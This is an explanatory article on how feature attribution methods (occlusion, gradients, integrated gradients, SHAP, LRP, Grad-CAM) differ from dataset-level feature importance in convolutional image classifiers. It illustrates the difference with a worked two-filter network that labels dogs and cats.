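# Feature importance and feature attribution in convolutional networks

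## The two questions and the terms they need

A convolutional network (CNN) is a neural network, a program that gets its settings from examples, and is used mainly to recognise images. According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), CNNs dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, after which a newer design, the transformer, took over.

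Suppose a convolutional network labels a photograph "dog". Feature attribution is the attempt to find what in that photograph produced the label, which might be the animal's face, its fur, or the grass under it. Feature importance is the attempt to find what the network depends on across photographs, meaning things whose absence would make its labels worse over thousands of pictures. In both cases, a feature is whatever receives a score: a pixel, a region of the image, the output of some part of the network, or a visual property such as texture.

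Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked the first question about a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. They slid a grey square over the picture and recorded, for each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct breed. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the ball still in view, the network labelled the picture "tennis ball". So the face mattered a great deal for that photograph. How much the network depends on dog faces in general is a separate question, and one photograph isn't enough to answer it because the network had to distinguish 1,000 classes, many of them unrelated to dogs.

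### What a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels high and 32 wide has three numbers per pixel (for red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all.

A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers that works as a pattern detector. In Li and colleagues' example, the filter measures 5 by 5 by 3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the filter's 75 numbers by the image number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The better the patch matches the pattern, the larger the sum tends to be. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a 32-by-32 image at 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid of responses. This grid is the filter's channel, which Li and colleagues call an activation map and Zeiler and Fergus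 call a feature map. Six filters give six channels. The network sets the negative responses to zero, then slides the next layer's filters over the stack of six channels in the same way, so these filters respond to arrangements of the simpler patterns that the earlier filters detect.

No programmer chooses the patterns. Zeiler and Fergus examined what their trained network's channels responded to and found corners and edges in the second layer, textures and printed text in the third, dog faces in the fourth, and whole dogs and keyboards in the fifth. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, found fur detectors in another image classifier, each of which responds to fur that parts in a particular direction. A companion essay, *Zoom In*, describes a dog-head detector that the network builds from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.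 Names like "fur detector" are how people interpret what a filter does, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their groupings are only for convenience.

Pooling shrinks a channel by replacing each neighbourhood with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest response, so a block of 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes 6. If the neighbourhood is the entire channel, only the strongest response anywhere in the image remains, and its location is lost.

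At the end, the network computes a score for each class by multiplying the numbers it has left by that class's weights, then adding up the results and a constant. The arithmetic is easiest to follow without any filters in between, as in an example from Stanford's computer vision course, CS231n (2025). The example uses an image of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is much lower, at −96.8.

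The softmax function can then turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "dog" may rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen, even if the score for "dog" stays the same. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to fit a class. They also tried probabilities, which produced less distinct images.

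Training sets the numbers in the filters and the weights. The network starts with arbitrary values and produces scores for images that people have already labeled. A loss function then measures how bad the scores are across the training data (course slides for Georgia Tech's *Deep Learning*). Training adjusts the filters and weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million images, going through the full set 70 times, which took about twelve days on a single graphics processor.

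A network can do well on its training data in ways that don't carry over to new images, so researchers hold back other images as test data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly. The network of Simonyan and colleagues, choosing among 1,000 classes, ranked the correct class first for 60.3% of the images in a held-out set. Accuracy depends only on whether each label is right, whereas the loss also depends on how strongly the scores favour the right answer or a wrong one.

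### A network with two filters

Networks of that size have too many filters for anyone to check an attribution or an importance score by hand, but a network with two filters is small enough.

One filter detects a fur pattern and the other a printed tag. For each filter the network takes the strongest response anywhere in the image and turns it into a yes or a no. Let *a* be 1 if the fur pattern turns up anywhere and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be 1 or 0 in the same way for the tag. The score is

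2*a* + 4*b* − 1

and the label is "dog" if the score is above zero, otherwise "cat".

The test data are 100 photographs, 50 of dogs and 50 of cats. All of the dogs and none of the cats have the fur pattern, so *a* = 1 for every dog and *a* = 0 for every cat. Ten of the dogs and ten of the cats carry a tag, so there are four kinds of image.

| Image | How many | *a* | *b* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
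| Dog with a tag | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | dog (right) |
| Dog without a tag | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | dog (right) |
| Cat with a tag | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | dog (wrong) |
| Cat without a tag | 40 | 0 | 0 | −1 | cat (right) |

The network gets 90 of the 100 images right, an accuracy of 90%. All ten mistakes are cats with tags. A tag adds 4 to the score and the constant subtracts 1, leaving 3, which is enough for the label "dog" even without a fur pattern.

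The loss penalizes those ten cats more heavily. With two classes, the usual way to turn a score into a probability is the logistic function, which maps a score of zero to 50%. It gives "dog" a probability of about 99% for a dog with a tag, 73% for a dog without one, 95% for a cat with a tag and 27% for a cat without one. The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Its average over the 100 photographs is 0.56, and the ten tagged cats account for more than half of that.

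The weights are deliberately odd. The tag has twice the weight of the fur pattern, yet in these photographs it carries no information about the species, because a fifth of the dogs and a fifth of the cats have one. The fur pattern alone separates dogs from cats perfectly. Training on these 100 images would be unlikely to produce a weight of 4 for the tag. Training on a collection in which tags appeared mostly on dogs could, and the network would keep that weight when applied to these photographs.

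Take one of the ten dogs with a tag. Its score is 5, and the first question is how much of that score to credit to the fur pattern and how much to the tag. The second question is how much worse the network would do on all 100 photographs without one filter or the other. The table contains enough information to answer both questions.

In real networks, a filter can respond strongly without having much effect on the label. One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a car with writing on it. The strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to the writing, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the grey square covered a wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the output depended more on a dog. The label depends on many channels at once, and on the weights applied after them as much as on their responses.

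### Where the two notions came from

The term "importance" came from statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced a method that predicts by a vote among many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. It predicted well, but he called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go", and he wanted at least to know which variables it was using. For each tree, he took the examples it had not trained on, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree. He then compared the forest's votes with the true labels. He measured the variable's importance by how much the error rate rose compared with leaving every variable intact.

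He tried it on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, where the task was to tell Republicans from Democrats by their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on this vote alone was wrong 4.3% of the time on test data, about as often as one trained on all 16.

In a second dataset, on diabetes, variable 8 ranked as the second most important, behind variable 2, but adding it to a forest that already had variable 2 only reduced the error from 29.7% to 29.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 repeats some of the information in variable 2. The forest uses both, so shuffling either one increases the error, even though variable 8 adds almost nothing new. His measure therefore identifies the variables the forest used, which are not necessarily the ones a person would need to collect.

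Statisticians also use shuffling to compute a feature's local importance for a single case, by counting how many more trees get that case wrong after the shuffle, but the figure for the whole dataset became standard. *Regional Explanations* (2026) cites Breiman among the foundations of global methods, which describe a model's behaviour over all its inputs, and says most of these methods have firm statistical guarantees. It finds much less theory behind two of the most popular local methods, which explain one prediction at a time.

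Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of a given class. They started with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, as in the four-pixel example above. In that case, the size of each weight measures how much its pixel counts, and the weights are the same for every image. For very small changes to a particular image, a deep network's score also behaves almost like a weighted sum. The weights in this approximation are the score's derivatives, or how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes them all, and their sizes can be drawn as a heat map. The approximation is different for each image, so the map applies only to the photograph it was computed from.

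Baehrens, Schroeter, Harmeling and colleagues (2009) had already used a similar idea outside image networks. Their paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained single decisions by the derivative of a class's probability at the data point, and Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged the similarity. Simonyan and colleagues' paper also included artificial images that maximize a class score, which are closer to the second question. They noted that such an image depicts the class in general, as the network has learned it, whereas the heat map is specific to one photograph.

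The two lines of work never agreed on terminology. Simonyan and colleagues wrote about the "importance" of pixels, but *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls their method one of the first for pixel attribution. The chapter also lists other names for such methods, including sensitivity map, feature relevance and feature contribution. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses "feature attribution" for the whole field and divides it into global and local feature importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution more narrowly as the decomposition of a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Their definition has the advantage that readers can tell from the name which question the numbers are meant to answer.

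Feature attribution gives each feature of one input a score for how much it contributed to the network's output. Feature importance is a score for how much a feature matters to the network over a whole dataset or a class of inputs.

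## Feature attribution: what contributed to one output

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution for a network that takes an input *x* with several features and produces a score for each class. For a chosen class, the attribution is a list of numbers *Rᵢ*, each giving the contribution of feature *xᵢ* to that class's score. *Rᵢ* is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Each class has its own attribution, so the same photograph has one for "dog" and another for "cat".

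A contribution also needs a point of comparison. The fur pattern adds 2 to a photograph's dog score compared with the same photograph without the pattern. Someone has to choose an input, called the baseline, to represent the photograph without the pattern. An attribution is therefore specific to one input, one output and one baseline, and changing any of them can change every contribution.

The dog with a tag has a score of 5. If the baseline is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, its score is −1, so there is a difference of 6 to divide up. The fur pattern contributes 2 and the tag contributes 4. The features here are the outputs of the two filters. If the features were pixels, the list of contributions would have one entry per pixel, and people usually draw it as a heat map.

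### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona and colleagues point out that researchers compute two different quantities under the name of attribution, and they use an example about money to separate them. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

*C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂

One more dollar in the first investment adds $1.05, and one more dollar in the second adds $10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second, regardless of how much each already holds. Suppose this person has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The capital is then $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, but it must be 10,000 to match the paper's total.) The first investment contributes more than ten times as much as the second, even though the capital is almost ten times as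 sensitive to the second.

Sensitivity is how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. Contribution is the part of the difference between the actual output and the baseline output that a method credits to a feature. In the two-filter network, if *b* can take values between 0 and 1, the score rises by 4 per unit of *b* in every photograph, so the sensitivity to the tag is 4 even in the 80 photographs without one. Against the all-zero baseline, the tag's contribution is 4 in the 20 photographs that have one and 0 in the others.

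Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution", which makes attribution easier to confuse with importance. "Local" refers to an infinitesimal change to the input, and "global" refers to the whole distance between the input and the baseline. Both describe a single input, so even a "global" attribution can change when the same model is given a different input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the same terms and note that another paper defines them differently.

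Sensitivity is useful for finding how to change an input to get a different output. It can be used to make adversarial images, which are photographs altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make the network mislabel them. Ancona and colleagues think that people who want to explain an output the network has already produced usually want to know each feature's contribution.

### Gradients and occlusion

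The heat maps of Simonyan and colleagues show sensitivities. Write *S* for the score of the chosen class. The gradient is the list of its derivatives, one per feature, and for a greyscale image their map is

*Rᵢ* = |∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*|

Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a pixel that counts against the class looks the same as one that counts for it.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

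*Rᵢ* = *xᵢ* · ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*

Researchers first proposed this multiplication to make heat maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues argue that it is better justified as a way to turn a sensitivity into an estimate of a contribution, with zero as the baseline. The estimate is exact when the score is a weighted sum. It gives $105,000 and $10,000 for the investments, and 2 and 4 for the tagged dog.

A deep network's score is seldom a weighted sum of its inputs, so the slope at the input can be a poor guide to what produced the score. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a function of one feature, *S*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to about 0.993 at *x* = 1, where it has flattened to a slope of about 0.034. Both the gradient and gradient times input assign the feature only 0.034, although it accounts for the entire 0.993. This problem is known as saturation.

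The two-filter network is an extreme case because it turns each filter's strongest response into a yes or a no. Making the tag slightly fainter doesn't change the score until the response falls below the threshold. The derivative of the score with respect to every pixel is zero unless a response is exactly at the threshold, so the heat map for the tagged dog is blank. Calculations for this network therefore have to start from *a* and *b*.

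Occlusion avoids derivatives by removing a feature and running the network again:

*Rᵢ* = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with *xᵢ* set to its baseline value)

The best-known version is Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, where the feature is an image region. Erasing the tag from the tagged dog lowers the score from 5 to 1, so the tag gets an attribution of 4. Erasing the fur pattern lowers it from 5 to 3, so the fur gets 2. The method needs a separate run for each feature, and Ancona and colleagues cite one elaborate variant that can take hours for a single image. The heat map also depends on the size of the square. In an illustration by Ancona and colleagues, it concentrates on the main subject only when the square is large.

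Removing features one at a time works badly when features depend on each other. Suppose one of the dogs wore two tags. Covering either tag leaves the other to trigger the filter, so *b* stays at 1 and occlusion gives both tags a score of zero, even though together they add 4. Occlusion makes the opposite error when two features work only in combination. Sarpong and Commey use the function *S* = *x*₁*x*₂ with both features equal to 1. Removing either one drops *S* from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 although *S* is only 1. Gradient times input gives the same total.

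### Methods whose contributions add up

Integrated gradients corrects the total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017, and it replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input:

*Rᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*

In practice, a program divides the line into 20 to 300 steps, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by the feature's total change along the line. The results sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. This holds because each small step changes the score by the sum, over all features, of the feature's slope times its change in that step. Adding up the steps gives the full change in score, and each feature's attribution is its part of that sum.

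For the product *x*₁*x*₂ with a baseline of zero, both features increase together from 0 to 1. The slope for *x*₁ is the current value of *x*₂, which averages ½ along the way, so each feature's attribution is ½ and the total is 1. For the saturating function, the method recovers the full 0.993.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how to divide it between the features. Instead of following a straight line, one could first raise *x*₁ to 1 and then raise *x*₂. The product stays at zero while *x*₁ rises, so *x*₁ gets no credit and *x*₂ gets all of it. The straight line has the advantage of treating the two features alike.

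The Shapley value deals with order by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. With features as the players, the formula is

*Rᵢ* = Σ over *T* of [ |*T*|! (*N* − |*T*| − 1)! / *N*! ] · [ *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*) ]

Here *N* is the number of features, *T* runs over every set of features that excludes feature *i*, and |*T*| is the number of features in *T*. The value *v*(*T*) is the network's score when only the features in *T* are present. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in *T* come before feature *i*. The second is the change in the score when feature *i* joins them. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never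 adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

The proof doesn't specify *v*, so anyone applying it to a network has to decide what score the network produces when a feature is missing. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually fills in missing features with values from a set of background data and averages the resulting scores. For the two-filter network, the 100 photographs can serve as the background. Across them, *a* averages 0.5, *b* averages 0.2, and the score averages 0.8.

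SHAP therefore starts from 0.8 when neither feature of the tagged dog is known. If the fur pattern is added first, *a* becomes 1 and the average score rises by 1, to 1.8. Adding the tag then raises it by 3.2, to 5. In the other order, the tag raises the average score from 0.8 to 4, again by 3.2, and the fur pattern adds the remaining 1. SHAP thus gives the fur 1 and the tag 3.2. These sum to 4.2, the dog's score of 5 minus the average of 0.8.

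Two features have only two orders, but the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features, programs have to sample the sets or orders, or use shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score, but it does so one layer at a time. It begins with the score itself and hands it back through the network, and each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it in proportion to what they supplied:

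*Rᵢ* = Σ over *j* of [ *zᵢⱼ* / (Σ over *k* of *zₖⱼ* + *bⱼ*) ] · *Rⱼ*

In this formula, *zᵢⱼ* is the value of unit *i* times the weight that connects it to unit *j*, and *bⱼ* is unit *j*'s constant. Programs add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The tagged dog's score of 5 is the sum of 2 from the fur, 4 from the tag and −1 from the constant, and the rule returns those amounts. A variant leaves the constant out of the denominator, so it divides the full 5 between the two features in the ratio 2 to 4, which gives about 1.67 and 3.33.

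Ancona and colleagues proved that basic LRP equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear step is to set negative responses to zero. Many convolutional networks fit this description, so agreement between the two heat maps shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The equivalence no longer holds when people apply different LRP rules at different layers, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey warn that some of these rules can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output.

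### Grad-CAM and its single coefficient

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. It usually takes its features from the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of responses to a fairly complex pattern. Write *Aₖ*(*p*) for the response of channel *k* at position *p*. The method first computes a coefficient for each channel, which is the average over all positions of the derivative of the class score:

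*αₖ* = average over *p* of ∂*S*/∂*Aₖ*(*p*)

It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its coefficient, and sets negative results to zero:

*L*(*p*) = max(0, Σ over *k* of *αₖAₖ*(*p*))

Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The result shows which regions supported the class, but its values don't sum to the difference between the class's score and a baseline score.

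*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, IJCAI 2025) criticizes Grad-CAM's coefficient, calling it "global" because the method applies it to the channel's whole map. This is another sense of "global", as the coefficient still concerns only one channel in one image. The problem is that later layers may treat the same response differently depending on where it occurs. Suppose a channel has only two positions, top and bottom, with a response of 3 at both. If the next layer gives the top position a weight of 2 and ignores the bottom one, the top contributes 6 to the score and the bottom contributes nothing. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives 2 and 0, gets a coefficient of 1, and marks both positions with a 3.

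To test how much this matters in practice, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, a standard image classifier, so that part of every photograph couldn't affect the output. They permanently set the weights leading out of the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer to zero, and trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The upper rows still receive information from much of the picture below them, because each position in that layer depends on a large patch of the image, but a strip along the bottom covering 24% of the image had no influence on the output. The network still performed reasonably well. Its top five choices included the correct class for 87.0% of held-out images, compared with 90.4% without this change.

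They then made images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the hidden strip, and measured each heat map's strength inside the strip as a percentage of its strength over the entire map. Strength here is the square root of the summed squares of the map's values, so a perfectly even map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on images assembled from photographs and 21.6% on artificially generated ones. EigenCAM, a method of the same family, scored over 50% on both. HiResCAM, which multiplies each response by the derivative at its own position before adding up the channels, scored exactly zero. In the two-position example, HiResCAM would give 6 to the top and 0 to the bottom.

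The hidden strip is an artificial setup. It shows that Grad-CAM can highlight something irrelevant, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks. In networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply a weighted sum, every position in a channel has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives loses nothing. The criticism applies to networks like VGG16, whose later layers have separate weights for each position.

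### How the baseline brings the dataset into a single score

The tagged dog's contributions are 2 and 4 against the all-zero baseline, and 1 and 3.2 against the dataset average. The effect of changing the baseline is clearer in the other kinds of photograph.

| Image | Score | Fur and tag, all-zero baseline | Fur and tag, SHAP with all 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a tag | 5 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3.2 |
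| Dog without a tag | 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and −0.8 |
| Cat with a tag | 3 | 0 and 4 | −1 and 3.2 |
| Cat without a tag | −1 | 0 and 0 | −1 and −0.8 |

A missing feature contributes nothing relative to the all-zero baseline, but it counts against "dog" relative to the average, because some of the other photographs have it. The dog without a tag loses 0.8, which is the tag's weight of 4 multiplied by 0.2, the fraction of photographs with a tag. The SHAP figures depend on all 100 photographs, whereas the all-zero figures would stay the same if the other photographs changed.

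Choosing a different background changes the attributions again. If the background contains only the 50 dogs, the tagged dog's fur gets 0, because every dog has the fur pattern, and its tag gets 3.2. If the background contains only the 50 cats, the fur gets 2 and the tag 3.2. The network and the photograph stay the same, and the person making the comparison has to decide whether to compare the dog with other dogs, with cats or with both.

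*VARSHAP* treats this dependence as a defect. Its experiment used invented data on three groups of patients, A, B and C, with two measurements per patient and a predicted response to treatment. In the first dataset, the same formula determined the response in all three groups, while in the second, group C followed a different formula in which the two measurements interacted. For a patient at the centre of group A, the prediction was the same in both datasets, but SHAP gave the second measurement a positive score with the first dataset and a negative score with the second. The same thing happened when the experimenters replaced the trained networks with the exact formulas, so training errors can't explain it.

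The result is a good reason not to use SHAP to find out how a model behaves close to one input. The changed number is still legitimate as a contribution, because SHAP compares the patient with the average over all groups, and that average changed when group C's responses did. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive method (one whose scores are supposed to sum to a total) needs a reference point, even if its users never mention one. In their example of the product *x*₁*x*₂, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. They regard both answers as valid.

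The alternative that *VARSHAP* proposes also depends on the dataset. It varies the features randomly around the input and measures how much less the output varies once a feature is fixed. The size of the random changes is proportional to each feature's variance in the training data. For a model that is a weighted sum, the score is minus the squared weight times the variance of the random changes, so it doesn't depend on the feature's actual value. Applied to *a* and *b* with the variances of the 100 photographs, this gives −1 for the fur and −2.56 for the tag. All 100 images get the same two numbers, whether or not they have a tag. The numbers measure sensitivity, adjusted for how much each feature varies, and don't show what contributed to the tagged dog's score in particular.

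A fixed baseline keeps the attribution from depending on the dataset, but the result still depends on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from black, so a black pixel always gets zero. A dog's black fur would get no attribution, however much the network depended on it. Other choices include a blurred copy of the photograph and the average of all the images, which for ImageNet is a uniform grey. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of the attribution for most features. Expected gradients averages the results of integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids dependence on any one image but makes the attribution depend on the dataset again.

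SHAP's users also have to choose whether to fill in missing features with values from the whole background or only from cases that match the features already known. Janzing and colleagues prefer the whole background, because matching gives a feature credit for other features that tend to accompany it. Aas and colleagues object that ignoring how features occur together creates combinations that never occur. In the 100 photographs the choice makes no difference, since tags are equally common on dogs and cats. If tags appeared mostly on dogs, matching would give the tag some of the credit for the fur that usually comes with it.

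### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found, as Sarpong and Commey report, that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order. Part of the disagreement arises because the methods were designed to measure different things.

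Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show this with simulated data. In one of their examples, the outcome is a sum of several terms, including a feature *X*₂ that averages 2. If *X*₂ is exactly 2 and the network has learned the formula perfectly, the gradient for *X*₂ is 1, because the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of the feature. Gradient times input gives 2, the amount that the feature adds relative to zero. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline gives 0, because *X*₂ is equal to its average. A ranking based on these numbers could place *X*₂ near the top or at the very bottom, depending on the method, even though all three values are correct.

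In their larger simulations, Koenen and Wright trained networks on data with 12 features whose true effects they knew, and repeated each set-up 200 times. They measured how closely each feature's attributions tracked its true effects across 1,000 test cases. When they centred and rescaled the data, most methods agreed well with the true effects and with one another. The exceptions were the plain gradient methods, which measure sensitivity, and a version of LRP that weights positive and negative relevance unequally. They conclude that the methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines.

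That conclusion is probably too strong for image networks. They measured agreement by correlation, which ignores any constant shift or stretching of the scores, and therefore most of the effect of changing the baseline. Gradient times input also became much less accurate when the effects were nonlinear, and choosing a different question does not justify that loss of accuracy. The networks had no convolutional layers, and the data had no correlated features or interactions between features, both of which are common in photographs.

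Yeh and colleagues give a more general reason to expect different answers. They score an attribution by its average squared error in predicting how the output changes over a chosen set of alterations to the input. If each alteration is a vanishingly small change to one feature, the best attribution is the gradient. If each alteration sets one feature to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the input is occlusion. If each alteration removes a random group of features, with suitable probabilities for groups of each size, that product is the Shapley value. A method that is best for one kind of alteration can be poor for another.

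The score is a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, so gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients, the Shapley value and basic LRP all assign 2 to the tagged dog's fur and 4 to its tag when the baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared are guaranteed to predict the effect of removing any group of features only if the model behaves like a weighted sum. In other models, that effect can depend on how the features combine, which one number per feature can't represent.

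They saw the consequences in a convolutional network that recognized handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion did not. They removed pixels one by one, starting with those that each method scored highest. Removing them in occlusion's order changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients changed it more. Occlusion had measured the effect of each pixel on its own, and blank pixels in the middle of a zero may matter little individually but a good deal as a group.

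## Feature importance: what a network depends on over a dataset

An attribution can start from one photograph and a baseline. Importance needs a whole collection of photographs, because it is a difference between two averages:

*Iᵢ* = average loss with feature *i* removed − average loss with feature *i* in place

Both averages run over the same dataset, and a positive value means the network does worse without the feature. For accuracy instead of loss, the order of subtraction is reversed so that a positive value has the same meaning.

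A feature's importance is defined relative to a dataset, so a claim that a feature is "important to this network" is incomplete unless it specifies the images. Setting the fur filter's output to zero cuts the two-filter network's accuracy on the 100 photographs from 90% to 50%. A second set of 100 photographs might contain 50 dogs with the fur pattern and a tag, and 50 cats with neither. The same network can label all of these correctly using the tag filter alone, so zeroing the fur filter does not reduce accuracy. The fur filter's importance is therefore 40 points on the original photographs and 0 on the new ones, although the network's weights have not changed.

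### Four choices that fix the number

Anyone who computes an importance score has to decide what to measure, which inputs to measure it over, how to remove the feature, and whether to retrain the network afterwards.

The simplest measure is the change in the output, such as the average change in the score or the number of images whose predicted label flips. It requires no correct labels and counts every dependence, whether it helps or hurts the network. Loss and accuracy count a dependence only to the extent that it makes the predictions better or worse, so a network that makes mistakes can change many of its outputs and keep the same accuracy. The two approaches agree if a model predicts perfectly and the loss is the squared error. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rise in loss then equals the average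 squared change in the prediction.

The inputs are usually held-out test images, but they can also be the images of one class. A filter that matters little overall may matter a lot for that class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most of the units it tested contributed mainly to a subset of the classes.

The quickest way to remove a filter is to set its output to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, this did significantly less damage than setting the output to its average over the dataset, even though the average may seem more neutral. A likely reason is that values a network rarely produces disrupt it most, and zero is common because the network replaces negative values with zero. Shuffling replaces the feature's value for each image with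 its value for another image, picked at random, which preserves the distribution of values over the dataset. Conditional resampling also draws a new value, but only from those that are plausible given the image's other features.

Retraining the network without a feature makes the biggest difference, because the new network can learn to use whatever else is available, while a network that is already trained can't adapt to the loss.

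### The measures as formulas

Ablation keeps the trained network *f* and fixes the feature at zero or at its average:

*Iᵢ* = accuracy of *f* − accuracy of *f* with feature *i* fixed

Permutation importance, which goes back to Breiman's random forests, also keeps the network but shuffles the feature among the *N* images:

*Iᵢ* = (1/*N*) Σ over *n* of [ *L*(*yₙ*, *f*(*xₙ* with feature *i* from image π(*n*))) − *L*(*yₙ*, *f*(*xₙ*)) ]

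Here *xₙ* is an image, *yₙ* its correct label, *L* the loss, and π a random reordering of the images.

One shuffle is partly a matter of luck. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, average over all possible pairs of different examples instead, and they define model reliance as a ratio:

MR(*f*) = *e*(switched) / *e*(original)

The denominator is the expected loss on ordinary data. The numerator is the expected loss when the feature comes from one randomly drawn example and everything else, including the label, comes from another. A value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means the loss stays the same. The value can fall below 1 if, for instance, a model treats a feature as evidence for a class when it is evidence against it. Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference in place of the ratio, which is more practical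 for a network that makes no errors, because the ratio would then divide by zero.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO ("covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input feature). It compares two models:

*Iᵢ* = E[ *L*(*Y*, *f*₋ᵢ(*X*₋ᵢ)) ] − E[ *L*(*Y*, *f*(*X*)) ]

E is the average over new data, *X*₋ᵢ is the input without feature *i*, and *f*₋ᵢ is a model trained from scratch on such inputs. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that LOCO is, up to scaling, a generalization of *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that an ordinary regression explains. LOCO takes a lot of compute because every feature needs its own training run.

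### Removing each filter from the example network

The table gives the results of zeroing and of shuffling each filter's yes-or-no output, using the original 100 photographs. The shuffling figures are averages over all possible shuffles.

| Removal | Accuracy (90% before) | Labels that change | Average change in score, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur set to zero | 50% | 40 | 1 |
| Tag set to zero | 100% | 10 | 0.8 |
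| Fur shuffled | 50% | 40 | 1 |
| Tag shuffled | 90% | 16 | 1.28 |

Zeroing the fur filter makes the network mislabel the 40 dogs without tags, in addition to the ten cats it already got wrong, so the fur's importance is 40 points. Zeroing the tag filter corrects the labels of those ten cats and changes no others, so the tag's importance is −10 points. A negative importance means that the network uses the tag but would label these photographs more accurately without it.

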